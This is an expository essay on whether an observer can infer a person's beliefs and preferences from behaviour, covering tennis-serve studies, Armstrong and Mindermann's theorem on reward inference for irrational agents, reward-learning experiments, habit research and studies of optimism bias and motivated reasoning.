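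An observer who already knows what someone wants can use that person's behaviour to find out what they believe. Professional tennis looks like a good place to try this, because the players almost certainly want to win. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied whether servers aim at the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game (a run of points in which the same player serves) and 0 for losing it. The remaining unknowns were the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely he is to win the point if it does.

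The main data covered ten pairings of elite men on hard courts, such as Rafael Nadal serving to Novak Djokovic, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves each. The odds could depend on the score and on where the server had aimed his last two first serves, since a player might do better by repeating a movement he has just made.

Anderson and colleagues first estimated the actual odds and calculated the best way to use them. In theory, a server who mixes his directions well should be equally likely to win whichever one he picks. If one direction did better, he should use it more until the receiver adjusted. They found that the directions were not equally good. Against Djokovic, Nadal won 71 per cent of his service games, and by their calculation he could have won about 92 per cent by aiming differently. They don't recommend that he try it for long, because the figure holds only if Djokovic doesn't adapt.

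They then asked what a server would have to believe for his choices to make sense. They concluded that servers mainly go wrong by misjudging their own and their opponents' strengths, and that, given those beliefs, the servers choose nearly as well as they could.

The beliefs that researchers infer from a tennis player's serves depend a good deal on what they assume he is trying to win. They tried three models, in which he plans ahead to win the whole service game, thinks only about the current point, or thinks only about the current serve. Nadal won 79 per cent of his service games against Roger Federer. If he was trying to win each game, his inferred beliefs imply that he would win only 64 per cent of them, which makes him a severe pessimist. If he was trying to win each point, they imply 81 per cent, which is about right. Among the ten pairings, the point-by-point model fitted best for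 four, the serve-by-serve model for three and the whole-game model for one. For the other two, a purely statistical description fitted better than any of them. So even in a sport where everybody wants to win, researchers need to know the reward more precisely than that to infer the beliefs.

Calling these estimates beliefs is also a problem, because the method fits a single set of odds both to where the server aimed and to what happened to the ball afterwards. The estimates are therefore a compromise between the actual odds and the odds that would justify his choices, so they may understate how wrong he was.

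The players may not be making mistakes at all. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analysed nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were remarkably close to what the theory predicts, with women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues reply that studies of this kind pool serves that should be kept apart. When they ignored the effect of previous serves in their own data, the chance of winning a point showed a statistically clear difference between serve directions in only two of the ten pairings. When they included that effect, the difference was clear in nine.

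So a lot depends on whether previous serves really affect the odds, and there is little direct evidence that they do. Anderson and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for only two of the ten pairings. They suggest that receivers may anticipate a repeated serve and cancel out its advantage. If they do, the server has less to gain from the pattern, and any mistake the server makes about it is smaller.

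An observer who knows a person's goal could also detect her false beliefs about how a machine responds to its controls. If she steers badly, she may be steering in a way that would work if the machine responded as she expects. After learning her beliefs about the controls from tasks with a known goal, the observer could use them to infer her goals in other tasks. This would work only if she kept the same beliefs about the controls across tasks and acted sensibly on them.

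### Or do they just like rallies?

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, studies how much risk servers take, using shot-by-shot records of professional matches from the volunteer project that Anderson and colleagues also used. A hard serve is more likely to miss but also more likely to win the point outright, while a safe serve more often leads to a rally. Most players serve more safely than they should if they only wanted to win points. Dupuy makes the opposite assumption from Anderson and colleagues, that players are perfect maximisers who know their odds, so he infers that they also want to win points by rallying.

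Dupuy estimates a positive taste for winning rallies in 119 of 151 players, statistically significant in 76 of them. Without this taste, a player would win about 0.4 percentage points more of his service points. That would raise his chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and his expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000. As evidence that players enjoy rallies, Dupuy quotes professionals on how much enjoyment matters to them. He also notes that top players spend about 90 per cent of their training on rallies, although servers win roughly 45 per cent of their points with serves that don't come back. The training time is weak evidence, because players might simply have more to learn about rallies.

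His results don't contradict the claim that servers have false beliefs about direction, since how hard to serve and where to aim are different decisions. But false beliefs could also explain the safe serves. Let x be the chance that a serve lands in, which is higher for safer serves. If it does land in, write f(x) for the chance that the server wins the point outright and k(x) for the chance that he wins it in a rally. In Dupuy's model, the server chooses x as if the value of a serve that lands in were:

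f(x) + m × k(x)

Here m is how much a point won in a rally is worth to the player, compared with 1 for a point won outright. A player with an m of 1.1 enjoys winning a rally 10 per cent more than winning with a serve. Another player might care only about winning but overestimate his chance of winning a rally by 10 per cent at every level of risk, thinking, for example, that it is 33 per cent when it is 30. He would also choose x as if the value were f(x) + 1.1 × k(x). The two players would serve identically on both first and second serves, so no number of recorded serves could show which of them enjoys winning rallies more and which is overconfident.

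Other evidence could tell the two players apart. If a coach showed both players how often they really win rallies, the overconfident one should start serving harder, and the one who enjoys rallies should not. Raising the stakes might also help. If the pleasure of a rally is the same on any court, it should count for less at a Grand Slam final than in an exhibition match, so m should fall towards 1. A player who has misjudged his chances would have no reason to serve differently for more money.

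## Can preferences be told apart from errors of reasoning?

The overconfident tennis player and the one who enjoys rallies each choose the serve that is best given their own beliefs and preferences. A third player might know his chances exactly, want only to win, and still serve too safely because he miscalculates. His mistake comes from how he gets from his beliefs and preferences to an action, not from the beliefs or preferences themselves.

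For a factorised agent, action = f(b, u). In the models of the last two sections, the observer knew f, which was either expected-utility maximisation or a noisy version of it. If people can reason badly, f is unknown too, along with b and u. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the corresponding part of their model the planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) fits a person with policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows how the world works, so a person's false beliefs count as part of her planner, along with her forgetfulness and biases.

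*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long things take will conclude that she wanted to finish on time. If he instead thinks her error is to overvalue the short term, he may conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

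### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Their proof takes p to be the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π, so p(R) = π for any R.

Suppose a man always enters the library by the left of two doors. Here are three pairs that fit him:

| Planner | Reward for going left | Reward for going right | What he does |
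| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: goes left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Goes left |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Goes left |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Goes left |

In the first description he wants nothing, in the second he loves going left, and in the third he hates going left but always does what he hates. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. A more sensible description might be that he wants to reach the reading room quickly and goes left out of habit, even though the right door is nearer. A librarian who accepted this description would tell him about the nearer door. If she accepted the second, she should leave him alone, and if she accepted the third, she should perhaps lock the left door.

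Telling him about the right door is a test much like showing the tennis players their real chances of winning a rally. It works only if we assume that news changes his beliefs and leaves his basic preferences alone, which is the fourth condition for factorisation. Without that assumption, the test adds nothing, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the man's whole policy, including what he would do after hearing any piece of news. If he would switch doors, the greedy description can say that he loves going left before he hears about the right door and loves going right afterwards. Watching a rational person in different surroundings can reduce the ambiguity that her policy leaves about her beliefs and rewards, but it can't reduce the ambiguity between preferences and errors.

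The ambiguity also matters in practice. Suppose the librarian has to choose a door for him, and he might value either door at anything from −1 to 1. If she picks left, and he values left at −1 and right at 1, he is 2 worse off than he could have been, which is the worst possible loss. If she tosses a coin instead, he gets 0 on average, a loss of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that she can't guarantee anything better, because whatever she does, some reward function makes his loss at least half the worst possible one.

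### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

The degenerate descriptions look contrived, and the usual way to avoid contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

For any pair that fits the man, applying the planner to the reward produces his policy. Adding one short instruction therefore turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. Adding a short instruction to ignore the reward likewise turns a program for the policy into a program for the indifferent pair. Suppose the shortest program for his policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each extra instruction takes 50 bits. Then every pair that fits needs at least 999,950 bits, and the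 indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,050.

Simplicity is also a poor way to distinguish a planner-reward pair (p, R) from its opposite, (−p, −R). Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. So if the man wants to reach the reading room and reasons fairly well, his behavior also fits a description of nearly the same length in which he wants to avoid the room and reasons very badly.

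Armstrong and Mindermann consider some repairs. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but not a mixture of them. In one such mixture, the man has no wants on weekdays, when he goes left regardless, and loves going left at weekends.

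This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the best action take few symbols, and they leave the exact threshold to intuition. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify.

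A more serious gap is that the argument doesn't establish whether the sensible pair is slightly longer or slightly shorter than the degenerate ones. This matters a great deal because the usual simplicity prior halves a description's probability for each extra bit, so 50 extra bits make it about a quadrillion times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include such details. The degenerate pairs can leave them out, because the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that the person always makes the same one. Armstrong and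 Mindermann can't prove the conjecture because they have no definition of "sensible", and a good definition would probably solve the original problem.

But a description can contain more information without needing a longer program. The shortest program that prints the first million digits of the square root of 2 presumably calculates the root, although its output is only digits. Similarly, the shortest program for the man's behaviour might work by representing what he wants and how he reasons. The indifferent pair would then be longer, because it would be that program with an extra instruction. Nobody knows whether the shortest program does work this way. Even if it does, somebody would still have to say which of its parts are wants, which are methods of satisfying them, and whether a quantity in it measures how good or how bad an outcome is. I therefore put more weight on the argument about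 opposites than on the conjecture.

### Is this Hume's gap?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is–ought gap. The person's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought", and nobody can infer the reward function from the behaviour without an extra assumption. They call such an assumption normative because it specifies which rewards are more likely and what counts as approximately rational.

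A small calculation shows what the assumption does. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the man likes the left door and that he likes the right one. She also thinks there is a probability q that he does what he likes, and otherwise he consistently does the opposite. When she sees him go left, Bayes' rule gives:

P(likes left | goes left) = (0.5 × q) / (0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q)) = q

If she started with q = 0.95, she is now 95 per cent sure that he likes the left door. If she started with q = 0.5, she has learned nothing. Watching him go left a thousand more times won't change either answer.

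Inferring what someone wants from what he does requires an extra assumption, but not the kind needed to cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Suppose a man feeds his neighbour's dog dark chocolate, knowing it will kill the dog. If we add that he reasons well and had no other purpose, it follows that he wanted the dog dead. It doesn't follow that the dog ought to die, or that anyone ought to help the man kill it. Wanting has a world-to-mind direction of fit, but what the man wants is still a fact about him.

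The word "normative" is still partly justified. Calling a choice an error means judging it by a standard for how people should pursue their aims, and people disagree about that standard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. But this standard concerns what someone should do given what she wants, so a poisoner can meet it perfectly.

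### Learning how someone reasons

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, and tested two assumptions that might make this possible. One is that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks, and the other is that the person is close to optimal. Their simulated agents moved around small grids where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, and some were over- or underconfident about whether a move would work. Each type also had a version that chose its moves partly at random.

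A neural network served as the planner. For the first assumption, the researchers trained it on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. For the second, they first trained it to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the real behaviour. Each score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards, averaged over 12 kinds of agent.

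| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| The same, without the optimal start | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating the theorem experimentally. Without the optimal start, the method inferred almost worthless rewards but still predicted behaviour well. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version with the optimal start.

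Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the neural network planned only approximately. For an optimal agent, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the two learning methods scored 86 to 87. But when the agent added random noise to its choices, the exact planner scored only 8.7 per cent, while both learning methods scored over 90. Shah and colleagues note that they tested no real people, and that their method makes the strong assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks. Someone may, for example, be overconfident about driving but timid about money.

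In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where the rewards are known. Their method came close to the maximum score for every kind of agent in Shah and colleagues' test. In another test, a simulated robot arm was supposed to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching toward the goal, like someone pointing. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. The method also did well when the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, which in the most extreme version was the mirror image of the goal.

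That arm is a lot like the anti-greedy man. The network could interpret it correctly because somebody had supplied the rewards during training, and behaviour alone doesn't contain that information. The method also requires the behaviour it interprets later to come from the same distribution as the behaviour it learned from. In a laboratory task, an experimenter can more or less fix what someone wants by paying her for it. Nobody can do this to find out whether she wants to move back to her home town, and she may reason quite differently about that.

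Someone's errors can even help an observer infer their preferences, once the observer knows what the errors are. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two prizes lie near a hole. A rational walker stays away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so the observer can't tell from her path which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize.

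### How weak can the assumption be?

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives a better idea of how much an observer has to assume, though it doesn't overturn the theorem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers people who are slightly mistaken about a task's objective, or who act either more randomly or less randomly than the observer supposes. If a noisily optimal agent with nearly the right rewards would behave as the person does, the inferred rewards carry over to new surroundings about as well as the person's own behaviour does. The guarantee excludes people whose behaviour never varies, so it wouldn't help with the man at the library.

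A weaker assumption is that someone is learning, and that her average loss compared with the best she could do shrinks towards zero. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an observer can then learn which action she prefers in each situation, but can learn nothing general about how she ranks the others. An observer that assumes noisy rationality can bound the error in its estimates of all the rewards. But the paper points out that a perfectly noisy-rational learner would have to know the exact value of each of her actions, which is implausible for people.

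Economists have found the same dependence on assumptions in models of ordinary shopping. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) shows that several well-known models of imperfect choice can explain the same data in more than one way, even when the data include what someone picks from every possible menu. But *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) finds that, for one form of bounded rationality, noisy choices between two options are enough to work out what would make people better off, as long as prices vary and the economist has the right model of the error. In robotics, where actions can vary continuously, Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 result that an arbitrarily small mistake in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large mistake in the inferred rewards.

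Other results strengthen the theorem's negative side. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers agents that learn by trial and error, and proves that a biased one can produce the same choices as an unbiased one in a different environment. Suppose a woman is choosing between two cafés, where 80 and 40 per cent of the coffees are good, but she misremembers a quarter of the good ones as bad and a quarter of the bad ones as good. Then the rates she remembers are:

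0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45

She will choose just like a woman with a perfect memory whose cafés actually serve good coffee 65 and 45 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell the two women apart, but one who has also tasted the coffee might.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two men who leave identical records, though one would want to be sent through the left door and the other through the right. Any method that uses only the records has the same chance of answering "left" for both men, so its chances of being right about each add up to at most 1. It must therefore be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time, however long the records are. The paper allows that experiments or reliable statements of preference could separate the two men, which would help an observer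 who has only watched them passively. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because what a man says he wants is also part of his policy, and the observer has to assume that his statements are reliable.

### Looking inside

The theorem is about behaviour, so facts about what goes on in someone's head might help. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two older versions of the problem. Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour, while David Lewis started from all the physical facts about the person. The paper adds a third version for computational systems, which starts from the algorithm the system runs.

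Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty of telling preferences from errors of reasoning with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Going by the cards alone, the chance of this is 1 in 990, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he is so confident. Her call fits both explanations, though the rewards they attribute to her are exact opposites. But if we could see that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and would call only if it was over a half, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

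This works only if we know that the quantity in her head is an estimate of her chance of winning. The variable has a helpful name in a printed program, but somebody has to work out what each brain state represents. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't satisfy Armstrong without a further rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off a snapshot of it.

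Such a rule doesn't have to be arbitrary, because it could rely on the pleasure and attention that Sinhababu counts as features of desire. If the man at the library brightens up when he hears that the reading room is open, and looks around for the quickest way there, this counts against describing him as hating the place. A sceptic could treat his pleasure as a sign of hatred too, but then it is unclear what she still means by "hate".

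### Preferences as a stance

Most people would never consider that the man might hate the reading room. They interpret each other's behaviour quickly and often agree on what it means. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from watching behaviour alone.

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, concludes that someone's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He compares this with Dennett's intentional stance, which we use to predict what someone will do. We use Armstrong's preference stance to find out what someone wants in order to satisfy it, and the best description for one purpose may not be the best for the other. People adopt the preference stance by instinct, using mental machinery that evolved for understanding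 other humans, and have even applied it to the weather. "Thor is angry" feels like a simpler explanation of thunder than electromagnetism to someone with that machinery, although it is much more complex. A machine without this instinct could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational, and Armstrong says that it "would not be wrong".

That last step goes beyond the theorem. A star's apparent brightness doesn't determine its distance, since a dim star nearby can look just like a bright one further off, but there is still a fact about how far away it is. To show that there is no fact about what someone wants, Armstrong would have to show that nothing else determines it either, including what goes on in the person's brain.

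*The AI is the model* gives a different reason for doubt. It says that people have desires only when we describe them at a suitable level of abstraction, and that no single level is the true one. In a detailed model, a dieter might want cake at nine in the evening and regret eating it by ten, while in a coarser one he wants to lose weight. This seems right, and it may mean that no single reward function is correct for him. But it doesn't make all reward functions equally good, since one that rewarded him for being ill would fit neither model.

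The fact that people agree about each other's wants is some evidence that they are right, because they have similar minds as well as shared assumptions. A woman who uses her own mind as a model of her brother's will often be right about what he wants if their minds work in similar ways. Her method should be less reliable for people who are less like her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

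## Do people keep their beliefs and preferences apart?

The results about planners and rewards concern what an observer can infer from behaviour. Experiments can help to answer a different question, about how minds work: whether people's beliefs and preferences vary independently. One useful experiment, which psychologists first did with rats, changes what an agent wants without changing what it knows, then checks whether it acts on the new combination straight away.

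In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. (Researchers usually create such an aversion by making a rat ill after it eats.) Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

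The rats could not have learned during this last stage that pressing now led to something nasty, because pressing led to nothing. The illness had not just made them sluggish either, since the control group also had an aversion, and a later test confirmed that it was about as strong. The rats must have combined their existing knowledge that the lever produces this food with the food's new value. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, say that this requires knowing what the action leads to and being able to evaluate the outcome by current needs, which correspond to b and u.

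This is good evidence for the first two conditions of factorisation. The same knowledge can occur with different wants, and the two together affect what the rat does. The rats kept what they knew about the lever when they became averse to the food, but it is less clear what changed. Perhaps they learned that the food makes them ill, in which case a belief changed and their existing preference not to be ill stayed the same. Or perhaps they came to find the taste disgusting, in which case a basic preference changed and the fourth condition failed.

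### Habits

De Wit and colleagues report that Dickinson and others later found a limit to this flexibility. After extensive training, rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. This breaks the second condition, because their action no longer depended on what they wanted. But an overtrained rat may still know what the lever does and dislike the food, and press out of habit, like the man who walks to his old office after changing jobs. The result therefore doesn't show that the rats' beliefs and wants had merged.

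The effect isn't universal even in rats. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no habits after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it right after having some.

A 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues reported the effect in people. Its 31 participants learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. But de Wit and colleagues failed to produce habits through extra training in all five of their experiments. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, after either two or 33 practice trials with each signal.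 The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The extra practice didn't make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal they no longer needed. Two of the other experiments used Tricomi's task, and two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, couldn't reproduce her result either.

Most participants in Pool's and Gera's studies didn't cut down on the supposedly unwanted snack, even after only one day of training. Both teams suggested that one day was enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, then announced that gold would now cost participants money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly pressed less for the gold, including 77 per cent of those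 with three days of training and 56 per cent of those with one, so more training didn't make people less responsive.

The people who responded least to the announcement also tended to rate the gold as more pleasant. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the data from the two snack studies. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so lingering wants probably don't explain every case. But an experimenter who assumes that people no longer want crisps once they are full will sometimes mistake a want for a habit.

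People return to old responses when they are in a hurry. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four signals. One group practised 4,000 times over four days, and another about 40 times. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the signals. The highly practised group pressed the old keys more often than the other group when they had to respond quickly, but the groups didn't differ when they had more than 0.6 seconds. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found a similar effect at longer response times. Extra practice biased responses made after 0.5 to 1 second, and the bias had largely gone after 2.5 to 3 seconds.

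These experiments change which key is right but leave what people want unchanged. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change after the same six days of training. When the right key changed, people often pressed the old one if they had less than half a second, and much less often if they had longer. When an outcome lost its value, they held back on about 83 per cent of the relevant trials even when they had to decide very fast, and extra time made little consistent difference.

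Some of the remaining slips may have come from missing beliefs. Participants' knowledge of which signal led to which outcome fell from 93 to 79 per cent between the first session and the last, and those who knew less tended to slip more, although this link was weak. Someone who has forgotten that the blue building leads to the outcome she no longer wants will respond to it as if she had a habit.

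So the second condition seems to hold fairly well for people in a laboratory who have a moment to think. Habits outside the laboratory may be stronger. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form and depend on familiar surroundings, which a few sessions at a computer can't imitate. An observer who assumes every action expresses a want will misread a commuter who takes her usual exit from the station while thinking about something else.

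### Good news and bad news

The third condition is that evidence changes beliefs by a rule that ignores what the person wants. In 2011, Tali Sharot and colleagues reported that people violate this condition. In their task, people estimate how likely they are to suffer each of about 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or a serious illness. They then see how common each misfortune is among people like them, and estimate their own chances again. They usually move their estimates further towards the true figure when it is lower than their first estimate than when it is higher.

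Punit Shah and colleagues objected that someone with no bias could show the same pattern. One of their reasons, described in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017), is that the task can misclassify news. Suppose a man puts his own chance of being robbed at 10 per cent and the average person's at 40 per cent. If he learns that the average is 30 per cent, the task counts this as bad news because 30 is more than 10. But it is good news for him, because the average is lower than he thought, so he should lower his own estimate too.

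Another reason is that the arithmetic of Bayes' rule isn't symmetrical. A woman might think her odds of getting a disease are half the average person's, perhaps because she doesn't smoke. The table shows what she should conclude if she learns that the average risk is 30 per cent.

| What she thought the average risk was | Her own risk, before | Her own risk, after | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
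| 40% | 25% | 17.6% | 7.4 down |
| 20% | 11.1% | 17.6% | 6.5 up |

She was wrong about the average by ten points in both cases, but she should revise her estimate of her own odds more after the good news. Someone who thinks her odds are the same as everyone else's should revise her estimate by ten points in either case.

Garrett and Sharot reply that their participants didn't, on average, rate their own odds as lower than the average person's. The ratio of the two had a mean of 1.12, whereas Shah's team had used a mean of 0.70 in its simulation. Their 32 participants also departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good news. The asymmetry remained when researchers also asked people to estimate the average risk and classified the news by those estimates. Garrett and Sharot's earlier *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014) found that prior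 beliefs explained the asymmetry in what people thought about risks to the population, but not in what they thought about risks to themselves.

Shah's team also found that people updated pessimistically about happy events, such as going to a friend's birthday party. If wishful thinking were responsible, people should have updated optimistically about these too. Garrett and Sharot attribute this to the choice of events, most of which had true rates below 50 per cent. This alone can create a bias. Suppose every true rate is 20 per cent and people guess at random between 0 and 100. Those who guess too high are wrong by 40 points on average, and those who guess too low by only 10. People therefore have further to move down than up, which looks like optimism about burglary and pessimism about parties. When Garrett and Sharot ran a new study with true rates centred on the middle of the scale, people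 updated more on good news for both kinds of event.

Researchers also disagree about whether people update asymmetrically about events they don't mind either way, such as buying laundry detergent. Burton and colleagues reported in 2022 that people do, which would suggest that the original effect has nothing to do with wants. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, found no such asymmetry in 100 new participants. They also say that Burton's own data don't support one. But the analyses they list for the pooled data are not strong evidence that there is no effect, because the p-value was 0.06 or 0.07 in three of the four and 0.001 in the other.

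The replies are persuasive about the details, but they come from the researchers whose finding was criticized. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* cites a different kind of evidence, a study in which 15 people with major depression updated more on bad news than 14 people without it. The asymmetry would be unlikely to vary with depression if it came only from how the task is scored, although these groups are very small.

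Even a real asymmetry might not violate the third condition. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* found that optimists overestimated how often an uncertain signal would bring a reward, and that their bias disappeared as they became less uncertain. Someone who starts out expecting good things and then follows Bayes' rule would behave this way. Her initial beliefs would match her wants, but her wants wouldn't affect how she learns.

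If the third condition fails, an observer who assumes it will misread people in a predictable way. Suppose a smoker hears that his risk of a stroke is much higher than he thought, barely changes his estimate, and goes on smoking. An observer who assumes he accepted the new figure will conclude that he doesn't much mind having a stroke.

### Skin cream and handguns

Politics seems to supply the clearest cases of people believing what they want to believe. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a small table of results. For some of them, it was about a skin cream:

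| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The rash got better for 75 per cent of those who used the cream and 84 per cent of those who didn't, so users did worse, although at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see that users did worse. Other people saw the same figures labelled as data on whether crime had fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. In this version, being good with numbers helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were the most divided.

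Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their numerical skill to protect beliefs that matter to their political group. The claim that more numerate people do this more hasn't held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a more basic objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). People on opposite sides of politics want different conclusions to be true, but they also start with different beliefs. Changing which side the evidence favors changes both how welcome and how surprising it is to each person, so a difference in their responses doesn't show that their preferences caused it.

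A calculation shows how far prior beliefs alone could go. Suppose a supporter of the handgun ban has a credence of 0.8 that such bans reduce crime, and a sceptic has a credence of 0.2. Both read a study that says they do. Both think there is an even chance that the study is reliable. A reliable study always gets the right answer, and an unreliable one is as likely to say one thing as the other. By Bayes' rule, their credences should then be:

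| | Supporter | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ban reduces crime, before | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The ban reduces crime, after | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| The study is reliable, before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The study is reliable, after | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The sceptic now thinks the study is probably unreliable and the supporter thinks it is probably sound, though neither has let a wish affect their reasoning. The third condition holds for both. Prior beliefs could explain Kahan's result too. Most people recheck a sum when the answer surprises them, and rechecking only helps those who can do the sum. Numerate people would then correct the tempting wrong answer mainly when it contradicted what they expected.

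In this case, an observer who didn't assume independence would wrongly conclude that the sceptic strongly wants the ban to fail, when she might be delighted if it worked. To separate the two explanations, researchers need people who have the same prior beliefs but want different answers, for example because the experimenter has paid them to hope for different ones.

### Are the exceptions the rule?

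*Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay by the AI company Conjecture, argues that such findings point to a problem with the usual model of a person. That model separates beliefs, values and a method of deciding, and treats each bias as noise on top. But people have a great many biases, and correcting for each one adds parameters to the model. The essay suggests that the need for so many corrections should make us suspicious of the model. Perhaps beliefs, values and methods of deciding are entangled from the start, and people have to work to separate them.

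In the essay's example, a man tells a colleague about a tool he would like to build. The colleague asks whether there is a better way to do it and whether it is worth the time. The man finds this hard to take because he liked the idea partly for being his own, as well as believing it would work. With some effort he can separate how useful the tool would be from how he feels about it, but only for this one question, and the result may still clash with the rest of what he thinks.

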